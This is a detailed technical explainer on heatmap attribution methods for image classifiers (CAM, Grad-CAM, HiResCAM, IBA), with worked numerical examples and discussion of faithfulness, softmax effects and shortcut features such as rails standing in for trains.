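# Class activation maps, Grad-CAM and information bottleneck attribution: explaining image classifiers with heatmaps

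## What a heatmap of a classifier's decision should show

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and gives a number to each class on a fixed list, such as "train", "bus" or "tabby cat". Through most of the 2010s, the usual image classifier was a convolutional neural network, which learns millions of internal weights from labelled photographs. People can't tell from reading those weights why the network classified a particular picture as "train". A heatmap, or attribution map, is one attempt to explain the decision with a grid of numbers over the photograph, normally shown in colour, that scores how much each region mattered to the network's output.

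Class activation mapping (CAM, 2015), Grad-CAM (2016) and information bottleneck attribution (IBA, 2020) are three ways to compute such a heatmap. All three work on the layers inside the network rather than on the pixels, so we explain the layers first.

### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across its input and records at each position how strongly the patch underneath matches the filter's pattern. These numbers, called activations, form a grid called a feature map. A layer has many filters, so it produces a stack of feature maps, one per channel. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a 2014 network used in much of the early work on heatmaps, produces 512. Each layer takes the previous layer's stack as its input. Filters in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, while filters in later layers respond to larger things such as wheels or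 faces.

VGG-16 halves the width and height of its grids four times before its last convolutional layer by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block, so a photograph 224 pixels wide becomes a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Because a filter slides over its input without rearranging it, the top-left cell still corresponds to the top left of the photograph. The match is rough because each cell sits over a square 16 pixels wide, while its receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, is 196 pixels wide. Pixels near the middle of that field usually have the most influence.

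*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gave the usual reason for reading a heatmap from this late, coarse stage. Deeper layers capture more about what an object is, but the fully connected layers that often follow the convolutional ones discard information about where it is. The last convolutional layers therefore offer the best compromise between identifying an object and locating it.

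The network then turns the grids into class scores. Some networks feed every cell into fully connected layers. Others use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with the mean of its values. The network then multiplies each mean by a weight for the class and adds up the products to get the class score, or logit. Finally, the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If the scores are 5 for "train", 3 for "tram" and 1 for "bus", the probability of "train" is 87 percent. If the tram score drops to 1, the probability of "train" rises to 96 percent, although its own score is unchanged. CAM and Grad-CAM avoid this effect by explaining the score before the softmax, while IBA uses the probability.

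Grad-CAM also needs gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to one activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation rises slightly and all the others in its layer stay fixed. If raising a cell by 0.01 raises the score for the class "train" by 0.03, the gradient there is 3. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradients for every cell of every feature map in a single backward pass, so it takes little compute. However, gradients describe the effect of a small change in an activation, which can differ considerably from the effect of removing the feature.

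### Which class, which image, which network

A heatmap should show which regions of a given image raised a given network's score for a given class.

The choice of class changes the map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, the paper that introduced CAM, computed maps of one photograph of a domed building for each of the network's top five predicted classes. The map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list several things a person might want to know: why the network made its prediction, even a wrong one; what evidence there is for the true class; or why the network predicted "car" rather than "truck". When a network classifies a train as a bus, the "bus" map helps to explain the mistake, and the "train" map shows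 what evidence for a train the network detected.

The network matters just as much, since two networks can give the same answer for different reasons. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant of Grad-CAM, to show people maps from two networks that had made identical predictions. They found that the maps helped people without training in the field pick out the stronger network.

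### A network that recognises trains by their tracks

Suppose nearly every train in the training photographs is on rails. These photographs are labeled only "train", with no location marked, so rails predict the label about as well as locomotives do, and a network can reach high accuracy by detecting rails.

Something similar happened in PASCAL VOC, a contest in recognising everyday objects. Samek and Müller recount that a winning method identified trains by the rails and boats by the water. The method was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that is not a deep network. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that the same kind of classifier used a copyright watermark to detect horses. When they removed the watermark from one photograph, the classifier no longer detected the horse.

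Convolutional networks show signs of the same behavior. In *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) took the regions that CAM highlighted for each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet challenge and grouped them by the network's internal features. A person then marked each group as object or distractor. For 182 classes, at least one group was a distractor, such as snow for snowmobiles.

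Researchers have judged heatmaps by three standards. For a network that recognizes trains by the tracks, these standards lead to different conclusions about what the heatmap should look like.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map shows what the network used, whether or not using it was sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it for language systems as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. For the network that relies on tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks, not the locomotive.

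Localisation is how well a map covers the object that people have marked in the image. The common measure is intersection over union, which is the area that the map and the marked outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. If the train fills 40 cells of a 14 by 14 grid and the faithful map highlights 30 cells along the rails, 5 of them inside the train's outline, the score is 5 divided by 65, or about 8 percent. A method that ignored the network and traced the largest object in the image could score close to 100 percent.

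Plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a person. It depends on who is looking, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) stresses, and user studies can measure it. Most people would accept a map that highlights the locomotive and would blame the method if it highlighted the gravel, but someone who had gone through the training photographs might think the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Here it would persuade an engineer that the network recognizes trains, and the engineer would discover the error only when somebody tested the network on a locomotive in a museum hall or a stretch of empty track.

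People can find a heatmap more convincing even when it is less faithful to the network's calculation. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) showed crowd workers pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from their own variant, HiResCAM. For the network they used, HiResCAM provably matches the calculation of the score, while Grad-CAM departs from it. For photographs of trains, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map more focused on the train 62 percent of the time and the HiResCAM map 16 percent.

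Part of the confusion between these standards comes from weakly supervised segmentation, a neighbouring field that uses CAM to make a first sketch of an object's outline, so that nobody has to draw outlines by hand. For this purpose, highlighting the rails along with the train is an error. In *Railroad is not a Train*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) counted 0.11 pixels of railroad wrongly labelled "train" for every correct train pixel in outlines from CAM, and 0.74 pixels of water for every correct boat pixel. When Kolesnikov and Lampert suppressed the distractor groups and retrained their segmentation model, its overlap with the true train outlines rose by 10.0 points on one set of photographs and 18.9 on another. Suppressing these groups improves the outlines, but it also removes evidence of how the classifier works.

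A bright cell over the rails also does not prove that the network used the rails, because that cell's receptive field may cover half the locomotive.

Draelos and Carin conclude that an explanation should never be graded by its overlap with an object's outline. Once a map is known to be faithful, however, they accept overlap as a way to learn about the model. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) applied this idea to CLIP, a model that matches photographs to text. They made their maps by blocking one group of similar image patches at a time and measuring how far the match with the text fell. By comparing the maps for wrong answers with the outlines of the objects, they attributed 9.1 percent of CLIP's errors on ImageNet to the background and 46.6 percent to confusion between look-alikes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang. They also found correct answers that relied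 on the background, which a count of right and wrong answers cannot reveal. For example, CLIP identified a water ouzel, a river bird, from the water around it. All of these findings depend on the maps being faithful.

### Why there is no answer key

Localisation is easy to score because people can outline the train in an image, but nobody can outline what a network used to classify it. Draelos and Carin point out that if people understood networks well enough to circle the regions behind each prediction, they would not need explanation methods. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020), which introduced IBA, states that "no ground truth exists" for attribution, and its example is again a locomotive on its tracks. If the map highlights the tracks, either the network really does use them or the map is wrong, and you can't tell which by looking at the map.

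An engineer can print out every weight and activation in the network, but the printout doesn't show how much each region of the image contributed to the score. The layers combine regions in ways that don't add up separately. For example, wheels may raise the train score a great deal when there are rails beneath them and hardly at all on tarmac. There are therefore several possible answers to how much of the score is due to the wheels, even though the arithmetic is fully known.

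Saying that a region "raised the score" also implies a comparison with something else that might have been there. Blacking out the rails may lower the train score by a different amount than replacing them with lawn. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between tests of faithfulness to such choices of comparison. It argues that faithfulness can be judged only against a definite claim about the model, which means that a heatmap without a stated claim is neither faithful nor unfaithful.

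The exception is a network in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then a sum over the cells of the feature maps, plus a constant, so each cell's share is exact. Draelos and Carin's proof for HiResCAM relies on this. The proof applies to the cells of the last feature maps but not to the pixels, because each cell depends on a wide area of the image. Draelos and Carin regard a proof of this kind as the only way to establish that a method is faithful. Most researchers rely on indirect tests, such as covering the highlighted region and measuring how the score changes. Researchers working on language models also rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary from one task or model to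 the next.

### CAM, Grad-CAM, IBA and their relatives

Zhou and colleagues published CAM in 2015, after noticing that a network with global average pooling can locate objects even when its training labels don't include their positions. CAM makes a heatmap for one class by adding up the last layer's feature maps, each multiplied by the classifier's weight for that class. Its error on the ImageNet localisation task was 37.1 percent, compared with 34.2 percent for AlexNet, an older network trained with marked object positions.

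CAM works only on networks that end this way, and converting another network means retraining it, often with some loss of accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM in 2016 to remove this restriction. It takes the weights from the gradients of the class score, so it works on existing convolutional networks without changes, including those used for captioning pictures or answering questions about them.

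In 2020, Schulz and colleagues raised a different objection, that a low value on existing maps did not guarantee that the network could do without that region. Their method, IBA, replaces parts of an internal layer with noise and searches for a setting that lets through little information while the network still predicts the class. It then measures in bits how much information from each region must remain. A region with zero bits is not needed for the prediction, although the network may still use it when there is no noise.

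CAM and Grad-CAM have grown into a large family of methods. In their August 2026 review, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues call it one of the most widely used groups of visual explanation methods and cover 57 papers that propose or analyse one. The true number is certainly higher, because they included only a handful of publishers. They also left out application studies that only show a Grad-CAM picture.

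They mainly conclude that the methods in this family are not interchangeable, because they explain different things. Grad-CAM picks out the feature maps that locally support a score. Score-CAM reruns the network on masked copies of the image to find which masks preserve the score. Feature Activation Mapping explains the network's internal representation of the image without reference to a class. Finer-CAM highlights what distinguishes a class from its closest competitor. In the network that relies on tracks, rails might count as much toward "tram" as toward "train". A Finer-CAM comparison of the two could then leave the rails dark in a photograph where Grad-CAM highlights them, and both maps could be right.

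## Computing a class activation map and a Grad-CAM map

CAM takes its weights for the feature maps from the network's final linear layer, while Grad-CAM calculates them from gradients. On a network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer, the two methods still produce essentially the same heatmap.

### Global average pooling

Before CAM, *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed global average pooling as a replacement for the fully connected layers at the end of a classifier. Those layers have a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, and they tend to overfit, fitting the training photographs too closely and doing worse on new ones. Averaging has no weights to train, and it makes the classifier less sensitive to where an object sits, because the mean stays the same when a pattern moves from one cell to another.

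Lin and colleagues tested the change on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. With a fully connected layer at the end, their network misclassified 11.59 percent of the test images. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the activations during training, reduced the error to 10.88 percent, and pooling reduced it to 10.41 percent.

Their network produced one feature map per class, and the mean of the "train" map was the score for "train", so each feature map was already a rough heatmap for its class. Zhou and colleagues used networks with one more linear layer between the pooling and the softmax. Such a network can have any number of feature maps, but all the classes share them, so no single map belongs to "train". CAM combines the shared maps into one map for each class.

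### Swapping the two sums

Suppose the last convolutional layer produces several feature maps with Z cells each. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of feature map k in row i and column j, and wₖ for the weight that the linear layer gives feature map k when it computes the score for "train". With global average pooling and one linear layer, the score is:

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The inner sum runs over cells and the outer one over feature maps. The order of two plain sums makes no difference to the total, so we can swap them:

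S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

The part in the large parentheses now has one value for each cell. That grid of values is the class activation map, and its mean is the class score.

Zhou and colleagues pooled by summing rather than averaging, so their map's values add up to the class score. This choice only changes the scale of the weights. A linear layer normally also adds a constant, called the bias, to each class score. They set it to zero and found that it had little or no effect on accuracy. In a network that keeps its biases, the score is the mean of the map plus the bias, and no region of the image accounts for the bias.

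We can compute a map by hand for a network with two feature maps, each two by two cells. In this example, the first feature map responds to rows of windows and the second to tarmac, and their weights for the class "train" are 2 and −1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tarmac | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| CAM for "train" | 8 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

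Both feature maps have a mean of 1, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which is also the mean of the CAM. The windows in the top left cell add 8/4 = 2 points to the score, and the tarmac in each of the bottom cells takes away half a point.

The swap works only if the network computes the score from the feature maps using weighted sums alone. VGG-16 instead has three fully connected layers between them, with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after each of the first two. For example, a unit might add the means of the two feature maps, subtract 1.5 and pass the result through a ReLU. If both means are 1, the output is 0.5. If either map becomes all zeros, the output is 0. No fixed weight for the windows can describe this unit, because the windows count only when there is tarmac as well.

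With a single fully connected layer and no pooling, each cell's share of the score is still exact, as Draelos and Carin prove for HiResCAM. But the layer has a different weight for every cell, and CAM needs one weight per feature map, which pooling guarantees.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature map, also gives one weight per map, but the score then depends on only one cell of each map. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet, a 2014 network from Google, with both kinds of pooling. The two versions classified about equally well, with errors of 35.0 percent for average pooling and 35.6 percent for max pooling. The version with average pooling located objects better, with a top-5 localization error of 43.0 percent against 45.3 percent. Zhou and colleagues explain that training with average pooling rewards a feature map for responding to more of the object, because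 each additional part raises the map's mean, whereas the maximum doesn't rise once the map has found the most distinctive part.

### What retraining cost

In 2015 most well-known classifiers lacked the form CAM needs, so Zhou and colleagues modified AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet. They removed the fully connected layers, along with some late convolutional layers where they wanted a finer grid. They then added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, the pooling and one linear layer, and trained the modified networks further on ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs.

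VGG's top-1 error, the share of photographs whose highest-scoring class is wrong, rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent. GoogLeNet's rose from 31.9 to 35.0 percent. AlexNet's rose most, from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9 percent.

A CAM made this way explains the rebuilt network, which is arguably a bigger problem than the lost accuracy. If an engineer wants to know why the original VGG classified a photograph as a train, the CAM instead explains the output of a network with different weights.

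Newer architectures have largely removed the need for retraining. Cai (2025) points out in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that ResNet, ResNeXt, EfficientNet, MobileNet and even the Swin Transformer now have global average pooling near the classifier. VGG-16 is an exception. The version Cai tested pools each feature map to a 7 by 7 grid rather than a single number.

### Grad-CAM, step by step

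Selvaraju and colleagues compute a Grad-CAM map in seven steps.

1. Choose a class and a layer. The class is usually the predicted one, even if the prediction is wrong. When a ResNet-18 took a tiger shark for a hammerhead, Cai found that the map for "hammerhead" covered the shark's tail. Any output with a gradient will do in place of a class score. For a model that answers questions about pictures, the map for the answer "red" covered the red bottom of a fire hydrant, and the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap. The layer is usually the last convolutional one.
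2. Run the image through the network and store the chosen layer's feature maps.
3. Backpropagate the class score, starting from a gradient of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all the others. This gives a grid of gradients for each feature map, one per cell.
4. Average each grid of gradients. The result is the weight of that feature map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
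6. Apply a ReLU, so that every negative cell becomes zero.
7. Divide by the largest value, so that the map runs from 0 to 1, and enlarge it to the size of the photograph. The enlargement fills in the values between neighbouring cells, which is where the smooth edges of the coloured patches come from.

In the two-map network, each cell affects the score only through the mean of its map's four cells. Raising one cell of the windows map by 1 raises that map's mean by 1/4 and the score by 2/4, so every gradient in the windows map is 0.5. Every gradient in the tarmac map is −0.25. The average gradients are therefore also 0.5 and −0.25. The remaining steps are as follows.

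| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × windows − 0.25 × tarmac | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After normalising | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The procedure is fast. Cai computed Grad-CAM maps on a ResNet-50 for all 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet in 30 minutes.

On networks such as VGG-16, step 4 introduces an approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow. It treats the score as though it rose in proportion to each feature map, at the rate that holds for this image. With several fully connected layers, that rate changes as the activations change and differs from cell to cell. Averaging discards the differences between cells, while HiResCAM keeps them by multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell.

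### Where CAM and Grad-CAM agree

The weighted sum in the table, 2, 0, −0.5, −0.5, is the earlier CAM divided by 4. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that for any network ending in global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM before the ReLU is CAM divided by Z, the number of cells. In such a network, the gradient of the score is wₖ/Z at every cell of feature map k, so the average gradient αₖ is also wₖ/Z. Normalising the map removes the factor of 1/Z. A bias in the linear layer doesn't affect the result, because the gradient of a constant is zero.

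ResNets have this form. The last grid of a ResNet-50 is 7 by 7 for a photograph 224 pixels wide, so its Grad-CAM map is the CAM divided by 49, with the negative cells set to zero. Computing it requires no retraining or gradients, since the weights are in the last layer.

The match holds only at the layer that feeds directly into the pooling. Cai warns that this is usually not the last convolution, because a normalisation layer and a ReLU typically come between the two. The two-map network shows what can go wrong, even without the normalisation layer. Suppose the last convolution gives 4, −1, −1, −2 for windows and −1, −5, 2, 2 for tarmac, in the table's cell order. The ReLU turns these into the two feature maps we started with, so the score is still 1.

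Grad-CAM can also be computed on the convolution's output, before the ReLU. Where the ReLU returns zero, the gradient is zero too, because a small change there doesn't affect the score. This leaves one gradient of 0.5 for windows, which averages to 0.125 over the four cells, and two gradients of −0.25 for tarmac, which average to −0.125. The weighted sum is 0.625, 0.5, −0.375, −0.5, and the finished map is 1, 0.8, 0, 0. The top right cell contributed nothing to the score, but the map shows it at 80 percent of full brightness. The ReLU removed the cell's tarmac activation of −5 from the network's calculation, but Grad-CAM multiplies that activation by a negative weight, which makes it positive.

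### Class score or probability

Step 3 uses the class score before the softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023) note in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that some published code uses the probability instead. The two can give very different maps, and a short derivation shows why.

Write y(c) for the score of class c and p(c) for its probability. If y(c) rises slightly, p(c) rises at the rate p(c)(1 − p(c)). If the score of some other class k rises, p(c) falls at the rate p(c)p(k). A single activation A usually affects the scores of all the classes at once, so its effect on p(c) is the sum of these effects, where k runs over the other classes:

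∂p(c)/∂A = p(c)(1 − p(c)) ∂y(c)/∂A − Σₖ p(c)p(k) ∂y(k)/∂A

The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p(c) is the sum of all the p(k), and the formula simplifies to:

∂p(c)/∂A = p(c) Σₖ p(k) ( ∂y(c)/∂A − ∂y(k)/∂A )

The remaining steps before the ReLU only average, multiply and add, so the resulting maps combine in the same way. Cai shows that the Grad-CAM map of class c's probability is a weighted sum of differences. Each difference is the score map of class c minus the score map of a rival class, weighted by the rival's probability.

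Adding a second class, "ferry", to the two-map network shows the effect. Its weights are 2 for windows and −2 for tarmac. Its CAM is 8, 0, −4, −4 and its score is 0, so the softmax gives "train" a probability of 73 percent. The CAM for "train" minus the CAM for "ferry" is 0, 0, 2, 2, which normalises to a probability map of 0, 0, 1, 1. This map highlights the tarmac, whereas the normalised score map, 1, 0, 0, 0, highlighted the windows.

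Both maps are correct. The windows raise the scores for "train" and "ferry" equally, by 2 points. The tarmac lowers both scores, but it lowers the "ferry" score more, so it makes "train" more probable. Cai shows a similar effect using a ResNet-18 and a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The score map for "tiger cat" also covered the dog, but the probability map did not.

The formula also shows a weakness of the probability map. Each difference is multiplied by p(c)p(k), and these factors add up to p(c)(1 − p(c)), which is 0.25 when the network gives the class a probability of 50 percent, about 0.01 at 99 percent, and almost zero near certainty. Normalising would scale the map back up if the arithmetic were exact, but single-precision arithmetic, which is common in neural networks, keeps only about seven digits. When the probability is extremely close to 1, the computed value of 1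 − p(c) is therefore exactly zero, and the predicted class drops out of the formula. A ResNet-18 gave one of Cai's photographs a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ of showing an axolotl, a kind of salamander. The score map covered the animal, but the probability map failed to highlight it.

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but they make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, and they count Grad-CAM among them. They also tried the logarithm of the probability and could barely see a difference in Grad-CAM's maps. This is expected because taking the logarithm only divides the whole map by p(c), and normalising removes that factor. The logarithm leaves in place the factor 1 − p(c), which causes the trouble when p(c) is close to 1.

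Cai proposes backpropagating the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the class probability. This adds comparisons with rival classes to the ordinary score map. When the network is nearly certain, the comparisons contribute little and the result is close to the score map alone. The combination worked for both the axolotl and the tiger cat. However, such a map is harder to interpret, because the balance between what raised the class score and what favoured the class over others shifts with the network's confidence.

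### Equal predictions, different maps

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every class score does not change the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore produce networks with the same output probabilities but very different score maps.

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, work out what this means for CAM. If you add the same constant to one feature map's weight for every class, all the class scores for any given image change by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. But every class's CAM gains the same multiple of that feature map. In the two-map network, adding 3 to both weights for tarmac makes the weight 2 for "train" and 1 for "ferry". The scores become 4 and 3, and the probability of "train" is still 73 percent. But the CAM for "train" changes from 8, 0, −2, −2 to 8, 0, 4, 4,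 so the tarmac now counts in favour of "train" instead of against it.

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, built such a pair on a real network by adding two different final layers, with identical predictions, to the same frozen layers. They then combined photographs of different classes into composite images and measured how much of the positive part of the heatmap fell on the correct photograph. The share was 65.7 percent for one version and 11.9 percent for the other. These heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation rather than CAM, but CAM uses the same final weights and has the same problem.

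Gairola and colleagues also trained final layers with binary cross-entropy, a training objective that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. This objective penalises raising all the scores together, because doing so makes the wrong classes look more likely. The maps became more specific to their class across a range of methods, including Grad-CAM.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, state the problem in its most general form. When maps add up to the class score, you can add any one grid of numbers to every class's map without changing the probabilities. They suggest looking at the difference between two classes' maps, because whatever was added to both cancels out. The difference between "train" and "ferry" is 0, 0, 2, 2 both before and after the change to the tarmac weights. Its mean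 is 1, which is the gap between the two scores, and the softmax gives 73 percent from that gap alone.

Setpal and Liu conclude that difference maps are more faithful to the prediction. That seems right if the question is why the network preferred one class to another. The CAM still explains the class score exactly, but people usually look at a heatmap to understand a prediction, which a single class score doesn't determine.

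Real networks are also less arbitrary than the algebra suggests, because training commonly includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among versions with equal predictions, the penalty is smallest when each feature map's weights average zero across the classes. In the two-map network, this version gives windows a weight of 0 for both classes, and gives tarmac 0.5 for "train" and −0.5 for "ferry", so the CAM already shows the comparison between the two classes. In an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, though, weight decay pulls the CAM towards a comparison with the average of all the classes, most of which nobody would mistake for a train.

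Another remedy, from Oh and Noh, is to train a second final layer with yes-or-no outputs and draw the heatmap from it, while the original layer still makes the predictions. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, this raised the share of ImageNet photographs with the right class and a well-placed box from 37.0 to 44.7 percent. On a ResNet-50, it lowered the share from 41.1 to 40.3 percent. The method looks useful for locating objects on some networks. Its drawback as an explanation is that the heatmap comes from weights that played no part in the prediction.

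### What ReLU and normalising hide

Before the ReLU, the values in the two-map network's Grad-CAM map were 2, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the score of 1. After the ReLU, they add up to 2. The top right cell, which had no effect on the score, now looks the same as the two bottom cells, which lowered it.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes. When they left it out, Grad-CAM's top-1 localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.65 to 74.98 percent, which is a strong argument for using the ReLU to locate objects. The negative cells are still part of what the network did, though, and Cai suggests treating the map before the ReLU as the real explanation.

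Cai also argues that a ReLU, if used, belongs after the weighted sum. Some variants apply it earlier, to the gradients or to the individual products. Suppose one feature map contributes 3 to a cell and another contributes −5. The cell's net effect is to lower the score by 2, so a ReLU after the sum leaves it blank. A ReLU on each product drops the −5 but keeps the 3, so the map highlights the cell.

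To see what the ReLU removed, Selvaraju and colleagues flip the sign of every gradient and run the remaining steps as before. In the example, this gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, which highlights the tarmac. They call the result a counterfactual explanation and say that removing what is in the highlighted regions would make the network more confident in the class. Removing the tarmac does raise the score for "train" from 1 to 2, but it also raises the score for "ferry" from 0 to 2, so the probability of "train" falls from 73 to 50 percent. A negated-gradient map shows which regions lower a class's score, but removing their contents may still make the network less confident in that class.

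Normalising hides how strong the evidence was. If both weights in the example were a hundred times smaller, the finished map would still be 1, 0, 0, 0. Every map with a positive cell reaches full brightness somewhere, whatever the class score. If no cell is positive, the ReLU leaves the map blank, and the program has to avoid dividing by zero.

This matters when someone asks for the map of a class to which the network gives almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues added noise, too faint for people to notice, to a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 percent. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still covered the dog and the cat. The researchers present this as robustness, and it does show that information about both animals remained in the feature maps. But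 someone who saw only the "boxer" map could not tell that the network had given that class almost no probability.

The map's largest value, which normalising discards, can be useful. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for a network's five highest-scoring classes and checked whether the brightest point of each map fell on an object of that class. If a map's largest value before normalising was below a threshold, they took the class to be absent, and counted this as correct if the image contained no such object. Grad-CAM was right 70.58 percent of the time, compared with 60.30 percent for c-MWP, an earlier method. Printing the class score and the map's largest value next to the picture would preserve this information.

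### The first localisation results

Both methods were first shown to work on the ImageNet localisation task, in which a program names the object in a photograph and draws a box around it. An answer counts as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the marked box with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. In the top-5 version, the program gets five guesses.

To turn a heatmap into a box, Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20 percent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. In 2015 their rebuilt GoogLeNet reached a top-5 error of 42.9 percent on the test photographs this way. They lowered it to 37.1 percent by drawing a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third, a rule they had tuned on the validation photographs. That came close to the 34.2 percent of AlexNet, a weaker network trained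 on marked boxes. A GoogLeNet trained on marked boxes had an error of 26.7 percent, so training without them added about ten points to the error on the same architecture.

In 2016 Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM on the original VGG-16 with CAM on the rebuilt one, using a threshold of 15 percent for Grad-CAM's boxes.

| Error on ImageNet validation photographs | Grad-CAM, original VGG-16 | CAM, rebuilt VGG-16 |
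|---|---|---|
| Wrong class, top-1 | 30.38% | 33.40% |
| Wrong class or box, top-1 | 56.51% | 57.20% |
| Wrong class or box, top-5 | 46.41% | 45.14% |

Grad-CAM did slightly better than CAM on the top-1 measure and worse on the top-5 measure. Its top-1 lead came from the original network being a better classifier than the rebuilt one CAM required. The original network classified 69.6 percent of the photographs correctly, and Grad-CAM drew a good box for 62 percent of those. The rebuilt network classified 66.6 percent correctly, and CAM drew a good box for 64 percent of those. Grad-CAM's real advantage was that it came this close to CAM without any retraining.

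Oh and Noh repeated the comparison in 2025 and found a much larger gap in CAM's favour. On VGG-16, the share of photographs with both the right class and a good box was 43.1 percent for CAM and 37.0 percent for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, it was 47.7 and 41.1 percent. Even when they supplied the correct class, CAM produced good boxes on ResNet-50 for 60.8 percent of the photographs and Grad-CAM for 55.3 percent. The ResNet-50 gap reflects a difference between the networks, because the two methods ran on separate classifiers, one with an accuracy of 73.9 percent and the other with 69.0. The formulas can't account for it, since on the same ResNet-50, at the layer before the pooling, the two maps are identical after the ReLU and normalising.

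## Choosing how the feature maps are weighted

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight and applies it to every cell. That causes errors when the later layers treat the same activation differently in different parts of the image.

### One weight for every cell

Suppose a network has one two-by-two feature map. It uses a fully connected layer, with a separate weight for each cell, instead of global average pooling. The bottom two rows of the table show the heatmaps before normalising.

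| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
| Layer's weight | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The class score is 2 × 3 + 4 × 0 = 6, and all of it comes from the top left cell. Changing the bottom right activation from 4 to 400 would leave the score at 6. The gradient at each cell equals the layer's weight there, so the average gradient is (3 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 1, so the bottom right cell is the brightest in the heatmap even though its weight is 0.

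HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which puts all 6 points in the top left cell. The Grad-CAM map also happens to add up to 6, so a heatmap can have the right total and still assign points to the wrong cells.

Averaging the gradients can also erase evidence. Parallel lines might raise the score for "train" at the bottom of a photograph, where they are probably rails, and lower it at the top. Say the weights are 2 in the bottom row and −2 in the top row, with an activation of 3 in one bottom cell and 1 in one top cell. The score is 6 − 2 = 4, but the average gradient is zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. HiResCAM assigns 6 to the bottom cell and −2 to the top cell.

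### What HiResCAM guarantees

Write gₖ(i, j) for the gradient of the class score at one cell of feature map k. Draelos and Carin define HiResCAM as:

H(i, j) = Σₖ gₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

Their guarantee covers networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In such a network the class score is:

S = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j) + b

The gradient at each cell is the weight wₖ(i, j), so HiResCAM's value at a cell is the sum of wₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j) over the feature maps. This is exactly what the cell adds to the score, and the values of all the cells add up to S − b. Setting all of a cell's activations to zero would lower the score by the cell's value, so every cell with a positive value raised the score.

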